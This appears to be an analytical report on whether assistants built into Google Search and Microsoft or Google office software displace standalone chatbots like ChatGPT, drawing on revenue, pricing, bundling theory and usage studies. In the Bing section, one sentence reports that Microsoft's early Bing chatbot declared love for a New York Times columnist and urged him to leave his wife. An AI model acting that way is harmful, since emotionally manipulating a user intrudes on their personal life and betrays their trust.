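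Alphabet's search revenue did not fall after AI Overviews launched. Annual growth in "Search and other", the reporting line that includes search, rose from 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. It then slowed to 17% in the second quarter and 12% in the third (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*). Third-quarter revenue was almost the same as the second quarter's.

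Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors on 28 October 2026 that "monetization in AI Mode is lower". Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company went public in 2004 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). In the same week, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% on the year and the average price per click rose 4%. Together these account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Clicks had risen 11% over the first nine months, so growth in clicks slowed while prices kept rising at the same rate. The filing also counts clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store, so it is an imperfect measure of the search results page.

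Searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua, but Alphabet does not give the rate. If it was above 12%, revenue per search fell. That fall could be harmless or serious depending on what people did before, and only Google has the records to tell which. A long question in AI Mode adds revenue, however little it earns, if nobody would have typed it into the old search box, but it costs Google money if it replaces three ordinary searches with advertisements beside them.

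Landymore also points to New York Times reporting that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This is weak evidence of trouble in search, because the main cause was that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. One marketer told the newspaper they had cut a client's monthly spending on search advertising from $2,000 to $500. Such cuts would matter if they became common, but the rising price per click suggests that advertisers as a group had not lost interest.

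Google's revenue kept growing while AI Overviews covered a large part of American search, so the figures so far contradict the claim that Google cannot afford to answer questions. There is better support for the weaker claim that the more Google's search page resembles a chatbot, the less each query earns, at least until the new advertising formats catch up.

### Microsoft puts a chatbot into Bing

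Microsoft tried the same thing more than a year before Google, when Bing had only about 3% of searches worldwide. On 7 February 2023 it announced a new Bing with a chatbot that used a more advanced OpenAI model than ChatGPT did at the time. Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Microsoft told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue.

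More than a million people joined the waiting list for Microsoft's Bing chatbot within two days. The chatbot was erratic, and in one long conversation it declared its love for a New York Times columnist and urged him to leave his wife, after which Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation. In March Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users and that about a third of the people trying the new version were new to Bing. It dropped the waiting list in May and later let people use the chatbot outside its own Edge browser.

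Bing's share of worldwide search rose by less than one percentage point after the chatbot launched, ending 2023 at 3.4%, according to StatCounter figures that Bloomberg reported in January 2024. By then Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot and begun to promote it as a separate product. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz put Bing's share at 5%.

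StatCounter calculates market share from the visits that search engines send to websites, so it would miss someone who got a complete answer from Bing's chatbot and clicked on nothing. Its figures may therefore understate the chatbot's success. But if many people had switched from Google to Bing, they would also have made many ordinary searches there, and those would have shown up in the figures.

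The episode suggests that embedding an assistant delivers it to people who already use the product but does little to attract anyone else. To try Bing's chatbot, a Google user had to hear about it and then change a habit of many years. The search experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports this explanation. More than a year after the launch, people still had to be paid to try Bing before they found that its AI chat was better than they had expected. Google did not have to pay people to try AI Overviews, because it added them to a page that billions already opened.

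Other problems contributed to Bing's failure to grow. The early chatbot was unreliable, and the waiting list and the restriction to Edge turned people away when curiosity was highest. Google's own launch in 2024 then removed much of the novelty. But these problems do not explain why ChatGPT, which had no search engine or browser behind it, gained hundreds of millions of users in the same period. People were much more willing to form a new habit around a new kind of product than to move an old habit to a search engine they thought they already knew.

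This narrows the first premise of the displacement argument. Incumbents can reach users almost for free only through products people already use out of habit, which means search for Google and office software for Microsoft.

### ChatGPT at a fifth of Google's volume

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said at a dinner in New York on 2 November 2026 that search-like queries to ChatGPT had reached about a fifth of Google's query volume. If that is right, people are taking many questions to a separate chatbot even though Google now answers them on its own page.

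Fry did not say which period or countries the comparison covered, or what figure it used for Google. It is also unclear what Fry counts as a search. According to Ehsan, it is roughly any question people would once have typed into an ordinary search engine. In Schwartz's account of the same interview, it is every time someone asks a question and ChatGPT searches the web. These definitions can give quite different totals. A question about the causes of the First World War fits the first definition even if ChatGPT answers without searching the web. A request to plan a holiday might fit only the second, because ChatGPT often searches the web without being asked.

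Outside estimates are lower. In February 2026 Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, put ChatGPT at about 12% of Google's volume for traditional kinds of search, and seoClarity, a similar company, estimated 7.5%. Ahrefs could get close to a fifth only by counting all of ChatGPT's prompts, including requests to write code or rephrase an email. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, compared with Google's 13.7 billion daily searches.

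A fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion a day. On that baseline, Fry's claim would mean that people now send ChatGPT more search-like queries than all the messages they sent it in mid-2025. This is possible because ChatGPT has grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, but they would have to average about 16 such queries a week each. In Evans's 2025 figures, four-fifths of users sent fewer than 20 messages of any kind a week.

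If Kantrowitz's 5% is about right, even the lowest estimate would put ChatGPT ahead of Bing. That would not show that Google had lost those queries, because Google's own searches were growing quickly at the same time and one person may ask both services the same thing. Some queries are also worth more money than others. If people use ChatGPT to understand a medical condition and Google to find a hotel, OpenAI could have a fifth of the volume but a much smaller share of the searches that advertisers will pay for.

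## Assistants bundled into office software

Microsoft's equivalent of Google's search page is Microsoft 365, a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and the chat and meetings program Teams. On its January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 450 million paid commercial seats, meaning seats bought by employers. Microsoft can sell these customers an assistant separately or include it in the suite. In economics, bundling means selling two products together for one price, and tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take the other.

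### How a free assistant can beat a better one

Suppose an office worker would pay up to $25 a month for a standalone assistant or up to $18 for the one embedded in the office suite, but has no use for both. If the suite includes its assistant at no extra charge, switching to the standalone one adds only $7 of value a month, so its developer can charge at most $7. If serving this worker costs the developer $9 a month, it has to give up the customer, and if most customers are similar, it leaves the market.

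Suppose the embedded assistant costs $4 to serve. Customers still choose it, even though it creates only $14 of value above its cost and the standalone product would create $16. Microsoft has to recover the $4, but it can do so through the price of the suite, where it doesn't affect the choice between assistants.

In general, a standalone developer can charge at most the extra value a customer gets from having both assistants instead of only the embedded one. The price it can charge therefore depends on how much the two overlap and on whether the customer can save money by refusing the embedded assistant.

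| Situation | Most the standalone developer can charge |
|---|---|
| The embedded assistant adds nothing to the bill | $7 |
| The same, but having both is worth $30 to the worker | $12 |
| The suite's price rises by $10, and every version includes the assistant | $7 |
| The suite's price rises by $10, but a version without the assistant stays at the old price | $17 |
| The embedded assistant is an optional extra at $30 | $25 |

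A higher price for the suite does not help the standalone developer if every version includes the assistant. The worker pays the extra $10 whichever assistant they use, so the increase matters only if it makes the customer abandon the suite. A cheaper version without the assistant does help the developer, because the customer can put the saving towards a rival. In the last row, the worker would not pay $30 for an assistant worth $18 to them, so the standalone developer faces no competition from it.

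Users also differ in how much more they value a standalone assistant than an embedded one. A programmer or analyst who values the standalone assistant at $60 and the embedded one at $25 would still pay up to $35 for the standalone one when the embedded one comes bundled. Standalone assistants lose light users to bundling first, and defaults also influence these users most.

### Why a company would bundle

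For a long time, many economists thought that bundling could not extend a monopoly, an argument associated with the University of Chicago. Suppose a monopolist's office suite is worth $40 to every customer and costs $10 to provide, and many companies sell equally good assistants at their cost of $8. Customers will pay at most $48 for the two together, because they can get the assistant elsewhere for $8. The monopolist then earns $30 a customer, the same as it would earn by selling the suite alone.

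In *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, Whinston (1989) pointed out that this argument assumes its conclusion. If the second market has many sellers, each with a constant cost per unit, bundling cannot drive them out. Whinston instead considered a rival with fixed costs, which it can recover only by selling enough. Training a frontier model is one such fixed cost.

Once the monopolist has committed to selling only the bundle, it loses both the $30 it would have earned on the suite and the sale of the assistant whenever a customer turns the bundle down. It therefore cuts the price of the bundle further than it would cut the price of a separate assistant. The rival loses sales, and if it can no longer cover its fixed costs, it leaves the market. Whinston called this strategic foreclosure.

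Bundling excludes a rival only under certain conditions. In Whinston's basic model, where everyone values the monopolist's main product equally, bundling also reduces the monopolist's own profit for as long as the rival stays. The monopolist would therefore bundle only if it expected to drive the rival out, and it needs a way to commit to bundling, such as designing the assistant so that customers cannot buy the suite without it. When customers differ in how much they value the main product, bundling can be profitable without such a commitment, but it fails to exclude the rival if many of the rival's customers have little use for the main product.

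This last condition protects ChatGPT to some extent. According to research cited in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), only 27% of ChatGPT use was for work, compared with 82 to 89% for Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The ChatGPT figure leaves out business accounts, so it understates work use. Even so, an employer's contract with Microsoft doesn't determine which assistant a student or a person planning a holiday chooses.

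Whinston also found a case in which the monopolist has no reason to exclude anyone. If people can use the second product only with the first, a better version of the second makes the first more valuable, and the monopolist can charge more for the first. Microsoft should therefore welcome an outside assistant that only repairs Excel formulas. It may have a reason to exclude an assistant that has other uses or could work equally well with a competing suite, and both are true of ChatGPT.

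In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, Nalebuff (2004) studied a company with market power in two products and a newcomer that can offer only one of them. Bundling lets the established company protect both products without setting a low price for either. To see the size of the effect, suppose both products cost nothing to copy, and buyers' valuations of each are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $10.

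- A company selling the products separately charges $5 for each and earns an average of $5 per potential buyer. If it sells only the pair, its best price is $8.16 and it earns $5.44.
- A newcomer with a perfect copy of one product can undercut the separate price of $5 slightly, take every buyer of that product, and earn almost $2.50 per potential buyer.
- Against the bundle, the newcomer's best price is about $3 and it earns $1.08, because it wins only people who care little about the other product.

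A newcomer with fixed costs of $2 per potential buyer would enter the market in the second case and stay out in the third. Without the threat of entry, bundling was worth only 44 cents to the established company, so keeping a rival out is the stronger motive. The comparison assumes that the established company doesn't change its prices. If it competed on price with a separately sold product, the price would fall to zero because the two products are identical, and the newcomer would earn less than it does against the bundle. But the established company would also earn nothing on that product, so the bundle is the more attractive defence.

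Microsoft only partly fits this model, because it has market power in office software but not in assistants, where ChatGPT leads. The model also assumes, as the envelopment model does, that an additional user costs nothing, which fits assistants poorly.

### What happens when each user costs money

*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) explains why a seller with no rivals might put hundreds of products into a single subscription. People disagree widely about the value of any one product, but much less about the average value of a large collection, since someone who cares little for one item will probably like another. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $10, a product sold separately earns the most at a price of $5, bringing in $2.50 per potential buyer. In a very large bundle, almost everybody's average valuation is close to $5 per product, so the seller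 can charge slightly less than that, sell to nearly everyone, and earn almost twice as much.

The advantage disappears if each copy costs too much to supply. With the same valuations, bundling two products earns less than selling them separately when each costs more than 14% of the highest valuation, or $1.40, to supply. For a very large bundle, the limit is 41%. But if 99% of people have no use for any given product, and the rest value it as before, the limit falls to 0.41%, or about four cents.

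The cost of running an assistant in office software depends on how much people use it. An employee who never opens it costs Microsoft almost nothing, which favours including it for everyone, but one who uses it all day costs much more to serve at the same flat price. A company in this position has reason to include a limited assistant in the suite and charge separately for heavier use.

### Teams and Slack

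Bundled and specialist office software have competed before, in workplace messaging. Slack opened to the public in 2014 and became popular with technology companies. Microsoft launched Teams in March 2017 and included it in most business subscriptions to Office at no extra charge. In July 2019 Microsoft said Teams had 13 million daily users, while Slack's latest figure was 10 million. By November, the figures were 20 million and 12 million.

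Slack's revenue still rose by about 43% in the year to January 2021, to roughly $900 million, though the company was losing money. Teams seems to have won mainly companies that Slack had not yet reached. By January 2021, Slack had complained to European regulators and agreed to sell itself for $27.7 billion to Salesforce, a maker of sales software, which kept Slack as one of its products.

Teams succeeded for reasons besides bundling. It combined messaging with video meetings, and its use multiplied when offices closed in 2020. A messaging service also works only if colleagues use the same one, so a manager who chose Teams chose it for the whole department. One person, however, can use Claude while the rest of the office uses Copilot. Microsoft also had little reason to limit how many messages people sent in Teams, whereas every request to an assistant uses costly computing power. In both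 respects, a standalone assistant has a better chance than Slack did.

### Access to a company's own files

Another advantage of an assistant inside office software, unrelated to price, is that it can read the documents and correspondence a question is about. *AI in the Enterprise* explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot combines language models with a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts, which it finds through a service called Microsoft Graph. Retrieval works as in a search engine, except that the index covers the company's own emails, documents, chats and calendars and records who may open each item. If an employee asks what the company promised a client about delivery dates, Copilot looks for relevant passages, removes any the employee may not open, and passes the rest to the model.

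A chatbot without access to company data can answer only if the employee knows which emails matter and copies them over. In the worked example, this access might raise the value of the embedded assistant from $18 to $23. The standalone developer could then charge only $2, even though its product was no worse than before.

The permissions check does not protect files that were shared too widely. Many companies have forgotten folders that are still open to the whole staff, and an assistant makes their contents much easier to find. The assistant may also choose an old version of a policy over the current one. In November 2026, Microsoft gave administrators a way to mark up to 100 internal sites as authoritative, so that Copilot's search ranks them higher (Microsoft, 2026).

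Standalone developers can get much of the same access. ChatGPT and Claude both offer connections to Microsoft's and Google's email and file storage, which a company's administrator can allow or block. These connections reduce the embedded assistant's advantage, but they rely on interfaces that the suite's owner designs and can charge for. Microsoft already bills by usage for the interface to Work IQ, its system built on customers' work data. The advantage is also smaller in a company that keeps its customer records in Salesforce and its conversations in Slack, because Microsoft must also connect to those systems from outside.

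### Google puts Gemini into every plan

Google at first sold Gemini as an extra for Google Workspace, its package of Gmail, Docs, Sheets and other programs. In January 2025 it stopped selling the extra, put Gemini into all its business plans and raised their prices. A US customer on the Business Standard plan had been paying $12 per person a month, plus $20 for each person who wanted Gemini. The new price was $14 with Gemini included.

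Charging every customer an extra $2 brings in the same revenue as charging one in ten an extra $20. If fewer than a tenth of Workspace users were buying Gemini, Google could earn more by including it for everyone at $2, as long as few customers left and the new users cost little to serve. Bundling also gave Gemini to people who would never have asked their employer to pay $20 for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic face the situation in the third row of the table. A Workspace customer who prefers ChatGPT still pays the $2 after refusing Gemini, so ChatGPT has to be worth its full price as a second assistant. Customers had to pay for Gemini to keep their email and documents on the same plan, so the decision is weak evidence of how much people value it.

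In the same month, Microsoft also added Copilot to Microsoft 365 subscriptions for households and raised the American price by $3. Existing subscribers could keep a plan without Copilot at the old price, and Australia's competition regulator later took Microsoft to court over how clearly it had told them about this option. A year later, consumer revenue from the suite was growing by 29% a year, while the number of subscriptions was growing by 6%. Most households had evidently kept subscribing at a higher price, but it is unclear from these figures how many of them wanted the assistant.

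### How Microsoft charges businesses for Copilot

Microsoft took a different approach with companies, selling them Microsoft 365 Copilot as an optional extra for $30 per person a month on top of the normal subscription. Because companies can refuse it, their purchases are better evidence of demand than Google's inclusion of Gemini in every plan. OpenAI and Anthropic charge $20 for a comparable seat, so bundling gives Microsoft no price advantage. Copilot has to compete on convenience and access to data, or on the employer's wish to avoid dealing with another supplier.

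Microsoft (2026) told investors that paid Copilot seats rose from 15 million in January 2026 to more than 30 million in July. Net additions more than doubled from one quarter to the next, so about 10 million or more of the new seats must have come between April and June. ABC News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026) noted that investors had been looking for signs that Copilot would eventually repay the spending behind it.

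Thirty million is still only about one in fifteen of the 450 million seats to which Microsoft could add Copilot. The realistic market is smaller, because some of the remaining seats belong to shop and factory staff who rarely write documents. But Copilot had been on sale for more than two and a half years, and it was not easy to sell at $30 a month per seat, even to existing customers whom Microsoft's sales force already visited. At that price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or about 3% of Microsoft's revenue, though discounts for large customers would make the real amount lower.

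Microsoft also sells Copilot in a larger bundle, the E7 licence, which includes E5 (the previous top version of the suite), the Entra security products and Agent 365, a program for supervising agents. Two months after the launch, hundreds of companies had bought millions of E7 seats, and the accounting firm EY had deployed it to 400,000 employees. By October, E7 had thousands of customers. These seats are weaker evidence of demand for the assistant, because a company might buy E7 for its security features and get Copilot with them. Many of the seats are probably also counted in the Copilot total.

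Such packages matter to Microsoft because it has few office workers left to sign up. Paid commercial seats grew by only 5% in the year to September 2026, mostly among small businesses and frontline workers, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that commercial cloud revenue from the suite grew by 18% over the same period, after an accounting adjustment. Revenue per seat therefore rose by about 12%. Copilot contributed to the rise, but so did other expensive licences and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's separate assistant for programmers.

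Microsoft also gives every business subscriber a basic assistant, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge. This part of its offer fits the bundling models best. Copilot Chat answers questions from the web and has limited access to work data. Full access to meetings, emails, chats and files, which accounts for most of Microsoft's data advantage, requires the $30 seat.

In November 2026 Microsoft began to ration Copilot Chat for people whose employers had not bought them a Copilot seat. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft does not publish the limits, that they can change during the day, and that administrators cannot see or adjust them. A user who reaches the limit usually gets an invitation to request a paid seat. Rationing makes sense for a product that costs money to run for each request, but it weakens the bundle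 because employees who run out of free answers have a reason to open ChatGPT.

Microsoft intends a paid seat to cover everyday work, such as summarising a document, and charges extra for longer tasks, in Copilot credits.

| | Copilot Chat | Microsoft 365 Copilot seat | Copilot credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No extra charge with a business subscription | $30 per person a month | 1 cent per credit |
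| Intended use | Questions and short tasks | Everyday work with full access to company data | Long tasks carried out by agents |
| Limits | Unpublished and variable | High enough that most people never reach them, according to Microsoft | A budget set by the administrator |

A light task, such as compiling a team's weekly status update, uses up to 300 credits, according to *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026). Preparing a briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation for a meeting can use up to 700, and analysing months of data can use more. At a cent per credit, one status update a week could add as much as $13 a month to the cost of a seat.

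Microsoft argues that its per-user licence is a better deal than the cheaper ones from OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers 15 kinds of everyday task that those companies' customers might have to pay extra for. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this comparison, and it also charges by usage for more demanding work.

Customers have been slow to accept usage-based billing. Microsoft planned to turn it on automatically for new small-business customers in November 2026, but postponed the change to December, and then to the first quarter of 2027 after complaints from companies that resell its software. The planned default limit is 4,000 credits per person a month, or $40, which is more than the price of the licence. In *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026), one reseller said that paying by usage can be the better choice because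 80% of a customer's users could be wasting their licences.

The move to credits makes Copilot's pricing more like OpenAI's and Anthropic's pricing for heavy use. Once a customer pays for each task, using the embedded assistant adds to the bill, and a standalone rival can compete for that task on price and quality. Bundling is likely to have its strongest effect on light work, which a fixed fee or free allowance covers.

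### Seats bought and seats used

A company can buy thousands of seats at once, but its employees may take months to find a use for them. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft reported in October 2026 that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. It gave no new total for Copilot seats. The increases are large, but without a starting number they don't show what share of paid seats people use on a given day.

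In July, Microsoft said that customers were reaching "high usage" of Copilot within days of deployment, down from months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, and an employee who asks Copilot for one meeting summary counts as active. Microsoft also said that average weekly engagement is on par with Outlook and Teams. That would be more impressive, but the company did not explain how it measures engagement or whether the average includes people who never open Copilot.

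*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment that gave Copilot to some employees at random and recorded what they did. An independent experiment of this kind would be the best check, but three of the four economists worked at Microsoft, and the company's marketing staff recruited the participants. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms put forward 7,137 workers. About half received Copilot, and the rest carried on as before. For six months, Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but not the content of their work.

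More than 90% of the workers with a licence used Copilot at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% when they first received it and held steady at about 37% in the last two months. Only 1.6% used it every week. Participants used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, and then in Outlook.

The employer made a bigger difference than the type of work. At one firm the average worker used Copilot in 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. A person's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while detailed records of their earlier email, meeting and document habits explained 12%. Training and management may account for some of the difference between firms, but the economists could not observe either. Putting an assistant into programs that everyone already uses was not enough to make people use it.

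Workers who received a Copilot licence, including those who ignored the software, spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than workers who did not receive one. The economists estimate that people who became regular users because of the licence, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. The true figure for regular users is lower if occasional users also saved time, because the estimate attributes the whole benefit to regular users.

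Time in meetings did not change. Some evidence suggested that regular Copilot users finished documents 5 to 25% faster, but they did not write noticeably more of them. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed the habits they could change alone, but not those that required agreement with coworkers. The median participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, so habits might change more in an office where everyone has it.

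The average saving of 1.3 hours a week is about five and a half hours a month. At $30 a month for a seat, an employer would pay a little over $5 for each hour saved. That is a bargain if employees do something useful with the time, but the experiment did not establish whether they did. The low price per hour also helps explain why companies buy seats for people who will use them only occasionally.

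Microsoft often reports larger savings in its publicity. It told investors that a trial at NHS England, which runs the English health service, had saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day, and that the service was giving Copilot to 505,000 people. Over a five-day week, that is about 3.6 hours, the same amount of time that Dillon and colleagues estimated regular users saved on email. Their estimate across everyone with a licence was about 16 minutes a day. The two studies measured different things, but a buyer who expects every employee to save as much time as a regular user will probably be disappointed.

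The participants in Dillon's experiment used an early version of Copilot, which has since improved a great deal. Newer evaluations mostly ask people for their opinions. Researchers and administrators in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) rated Copilot as useful both at the start and later, and the researchers' ratings rose with experience. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), by contrast, employees of an American state transport department rated Copilot as significantly less useful after trying it, while most of their other opinions hardly changed. Although these employees used Outlook, Word and Excel all the time, 81% had little or no previous experience of Copilot. They may have expected too much at first, in which case the lower ratings do not mean that they found it useless.

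None of these evaluations measured whether people who received Copilot stopped using a general-purpose chatbot. In Dillon's experiment, both groups could use ChatGPT throughout, and Microsoft's records did not include their ChatGPT use.

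## How far users have moved

If a good enough embedded assistant replaces a separate chatbot, people who have an embedded assistant should be opening ChatGPT less often. Public usage figures are a poor guide to whether this is happening. Two estimates from 2026 seem to disagree even about how dominant ChatGPT is, and both leave out most use of assistants built into search pages, office software and phones.

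### 46% of users, 81% of sessions

At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower reported by Nolan (2026). The marketing agency Graphite estimated that in September ChatGPT had more than 81% of the activity on six chatbots and that no rival reached 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

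ChatGPT's share did not almost double over one summer. Sensor Tower's measure, True Audience, is the number of different people who use a service through its app or website (Huang, 2026, *State of AI 2026*). A monthly active user is normally anyone who uses a product at least once in a month, so a person who asks ChatGPT a single question counts as much as one who works in it all day.

Graphite counts sessions using data from Similarweb. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier edition of the same research, defines a website session as ending after 30 minutes without activity or at midnight, and an app session as a period of active use with no fixed cut-off. Someone who checks ChatGPT five times in an hour may therefore add five sessions in the app but would add only one on the website. This difference matters because 83% of sessions took place in apps.

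Sensor Tower and Graphite also differ in how they handle people who use several chatbots. *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's monthly user counts as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by that service's market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in each case. This total is probably the sum of every service's users, in which a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice. Graphite avoids user counts because it cannot remove such duplicates.

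The choice of measure can make a large difference. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 use only ChatGPT, 30 use only Gemini and 20 use both. ChatGPT's users each open it 40 times a month, and Gemini's users each open it 14 times.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Share of users, counting people with both twice | 58% | 42% |
| Sessions in a month | 2,800 | 700 |
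| Share of sessions | 80% | 20% |

The real figures fit this pattern. Dividing Graphite's 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions by Sensor Tower's user count gives about 56 sessions per person a month. The same calculation for Gemini gives fewer than 12. The counts are four months apart, so these figures are rough, but ChatGPT's users clearly open it far more often than Gemini's users open Gemini.

ChatGPT's lead is smaller in time spent than in sessions. Huang reports about 215 minutes a month for each ChatGPT user, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the number of users gives ChatGPT roughly 71% of the time people spend on the three. Short visits probably explain some of ChatGPT's lead in sessions, so time may be the fairer measure of how much people rely on each service.

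Graphite's results also depend on which services it counts. It includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, but not Meta AI or Microsoft's Copilot. Most of the sessions come from Similarweb's app data, which Graphite could not check against any company's own records. Graphite's chief executive, who wrote the earlier edition, acknowledged a financial interest in making AI look large, since the company sells advice on how to be found in search engines and chatbots.

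### Losing share without losing users

Suppose 30 of the people who used only ChatGPT also start using Gemini 14 times a month and keep using ChatGPT as before. ChatGPT's share of users falls from 58% to 47%, and its share of sessions from 80% to 71%, even though it has lost no users or sessions.

Much of ChatGPT's lost share seems to be of this kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025. According to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced 900 million in February 2026 and 1.2 billion on 29 September. ChatGPT's share in Sensor Tower's data fell below half while its user numbers were growing.

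In June 2026 ChatGPT's share of Americans' daily chatbot app use rose for the first time in eleven months, although its number of daily users fell by 1.7%, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Its share rose because its rivals did worse. By July the bank BNP Paribas found that ChatGPT was regaining ground on Gemini in both web visits and daily app users, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Holds The AI Crown As Gemini Slips And Claude Keeps Climbing* (2026).

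The share of people who use several chatbots depends on what counts as use. Apptopia counted only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. By that standard, 86% of American users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The overlap between apps was much larger when a single opening counted as use.

In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). About half of the 5,119 respondents used chatbots, according to *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent*. With Grok and Character.ai included, the percentages add up to 116, so the average chatbot user had tried more than two. Most people apparently try several and settle on one, much as Demirer and colleagues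 found among businesses buying models through Azure.

Apptopia also compared how much time people spent in a chatbot app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded another, for four pairs of apps. In three pairs, people spent more time in the app they already had. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. There was no comparison group, so these changes could partly reflect why people were looking for a new app. Someone starting a large project, for example, might use every chatbot more. Still, the results give little support to the idea that when people use one chatbot more, they always use another less.

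### Rival chatbots are a separate threat

Much of the share ChatGPT lost went to the Gemini app. Huang attributes the app's growth to its integration with Android and to Google's other services, which makes it good evidence for the first premise of the displacement argument, that incumbents can reach users cheaply. It is weaker evidence for the second premise, that an assistant built into search makes chatbots unnecessary, because a person who opens the Gemini app to plan a holiday is still using a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI loses the customer either way, but if Google wins mainly through the Gemini app, the standalone chatbot survives as a product, supplied by Google instead of OpenAI.

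Distribution does not explain Claude's growth, because Anthropic has no phone system, browser or office suite. Claude's audience in May 2026 was more than five times as large as a year before, and its American share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%. Some of the gain followed a political dispute. In March, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the normal rate. For five days, Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT.

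The episode shows that a chatbot can grow quickly without being anyone's default, and that some of ChatGPT's users can leave within days, which is a concern for a company that relies on habit. We can learn little from it about embedded assistants, since the people who left went to another app that they had to find and install.

### Use that the chatbot figures miss

Sensor Tower estimates that Meta AI has less than 5% of the market, or at most 120 million people based on its market total. A year earlier, Meta counted a billion, including people who used Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps. Sensor Tower's figure evidently excludes almost all of that use.

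Suppose, in the earlier example, that Google's search page takes a quarter of each chatbot's sessions. ChatGPT would still have 58% of users and 80% of sessions, because neither total includes the search page. Market shares among chatbots could therefore stay steady while embedded assistants took business from all of them.

The owners of embedded assistants publish figures of their own, but they count very different things.

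| Embedded assistant | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | More than 2.5 billion a month | People whose searches bring up an overview, whether or not they read it |
| AI Mode | More than 1 billion a month | People who use it at least once |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month in May 2025 | People who use it at least once in any of Meta's apps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | More than 30 million | Paid licences, including unused ones |

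None of these figures shows whether the same people now use ChatGPT less. Southern (2026) reports in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that Graphite's November 2026 update dropped its earlier comparison of chatbots with search engines as unreliable.

Totals are more useful than shares here. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026. Its weekly users grew by 29% between July and February alone, so the average user must have opened it about a fifth less often. Over roughly the same year, Google nearly tripled the proportion of American searches that show an AI Overview. These changes are consistent with people starting to get quick answers from the search page and saving ChatGPT for harder questions.

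Other explanations fit the data at least as well. Late adopters tend to use a product lightly, which lowers the average even if nobody changes their habits. According to Graphite's earlier edition, chatbot use kept growing rapidly in the United States during the second half of 2025, while the worldwide total stayed flat. Google had offered overviews to the American public since 2024, so if they were the cause, growth would probably have slowed there too. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that ChatGPT's app users averaged 17 minutes a day in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. ChatGPT's sessions began to rise again in July 2026, when AI Mode was still expanding.

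*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of a representative American panel from 2019 to 2024 and compared people who took up chatbots at different times. After people started using a chatbot, they searched more for a short while and visited a wider range of websites for much longer. Within individual browsing sessions, they mostly used chatbots alongside ordinary search and rarely used a chatbot alone. These results suggest that chatbots and search began as complements, although people who start using chatbots may differ from those who wait, and the records end in the year AI Overviews launched.

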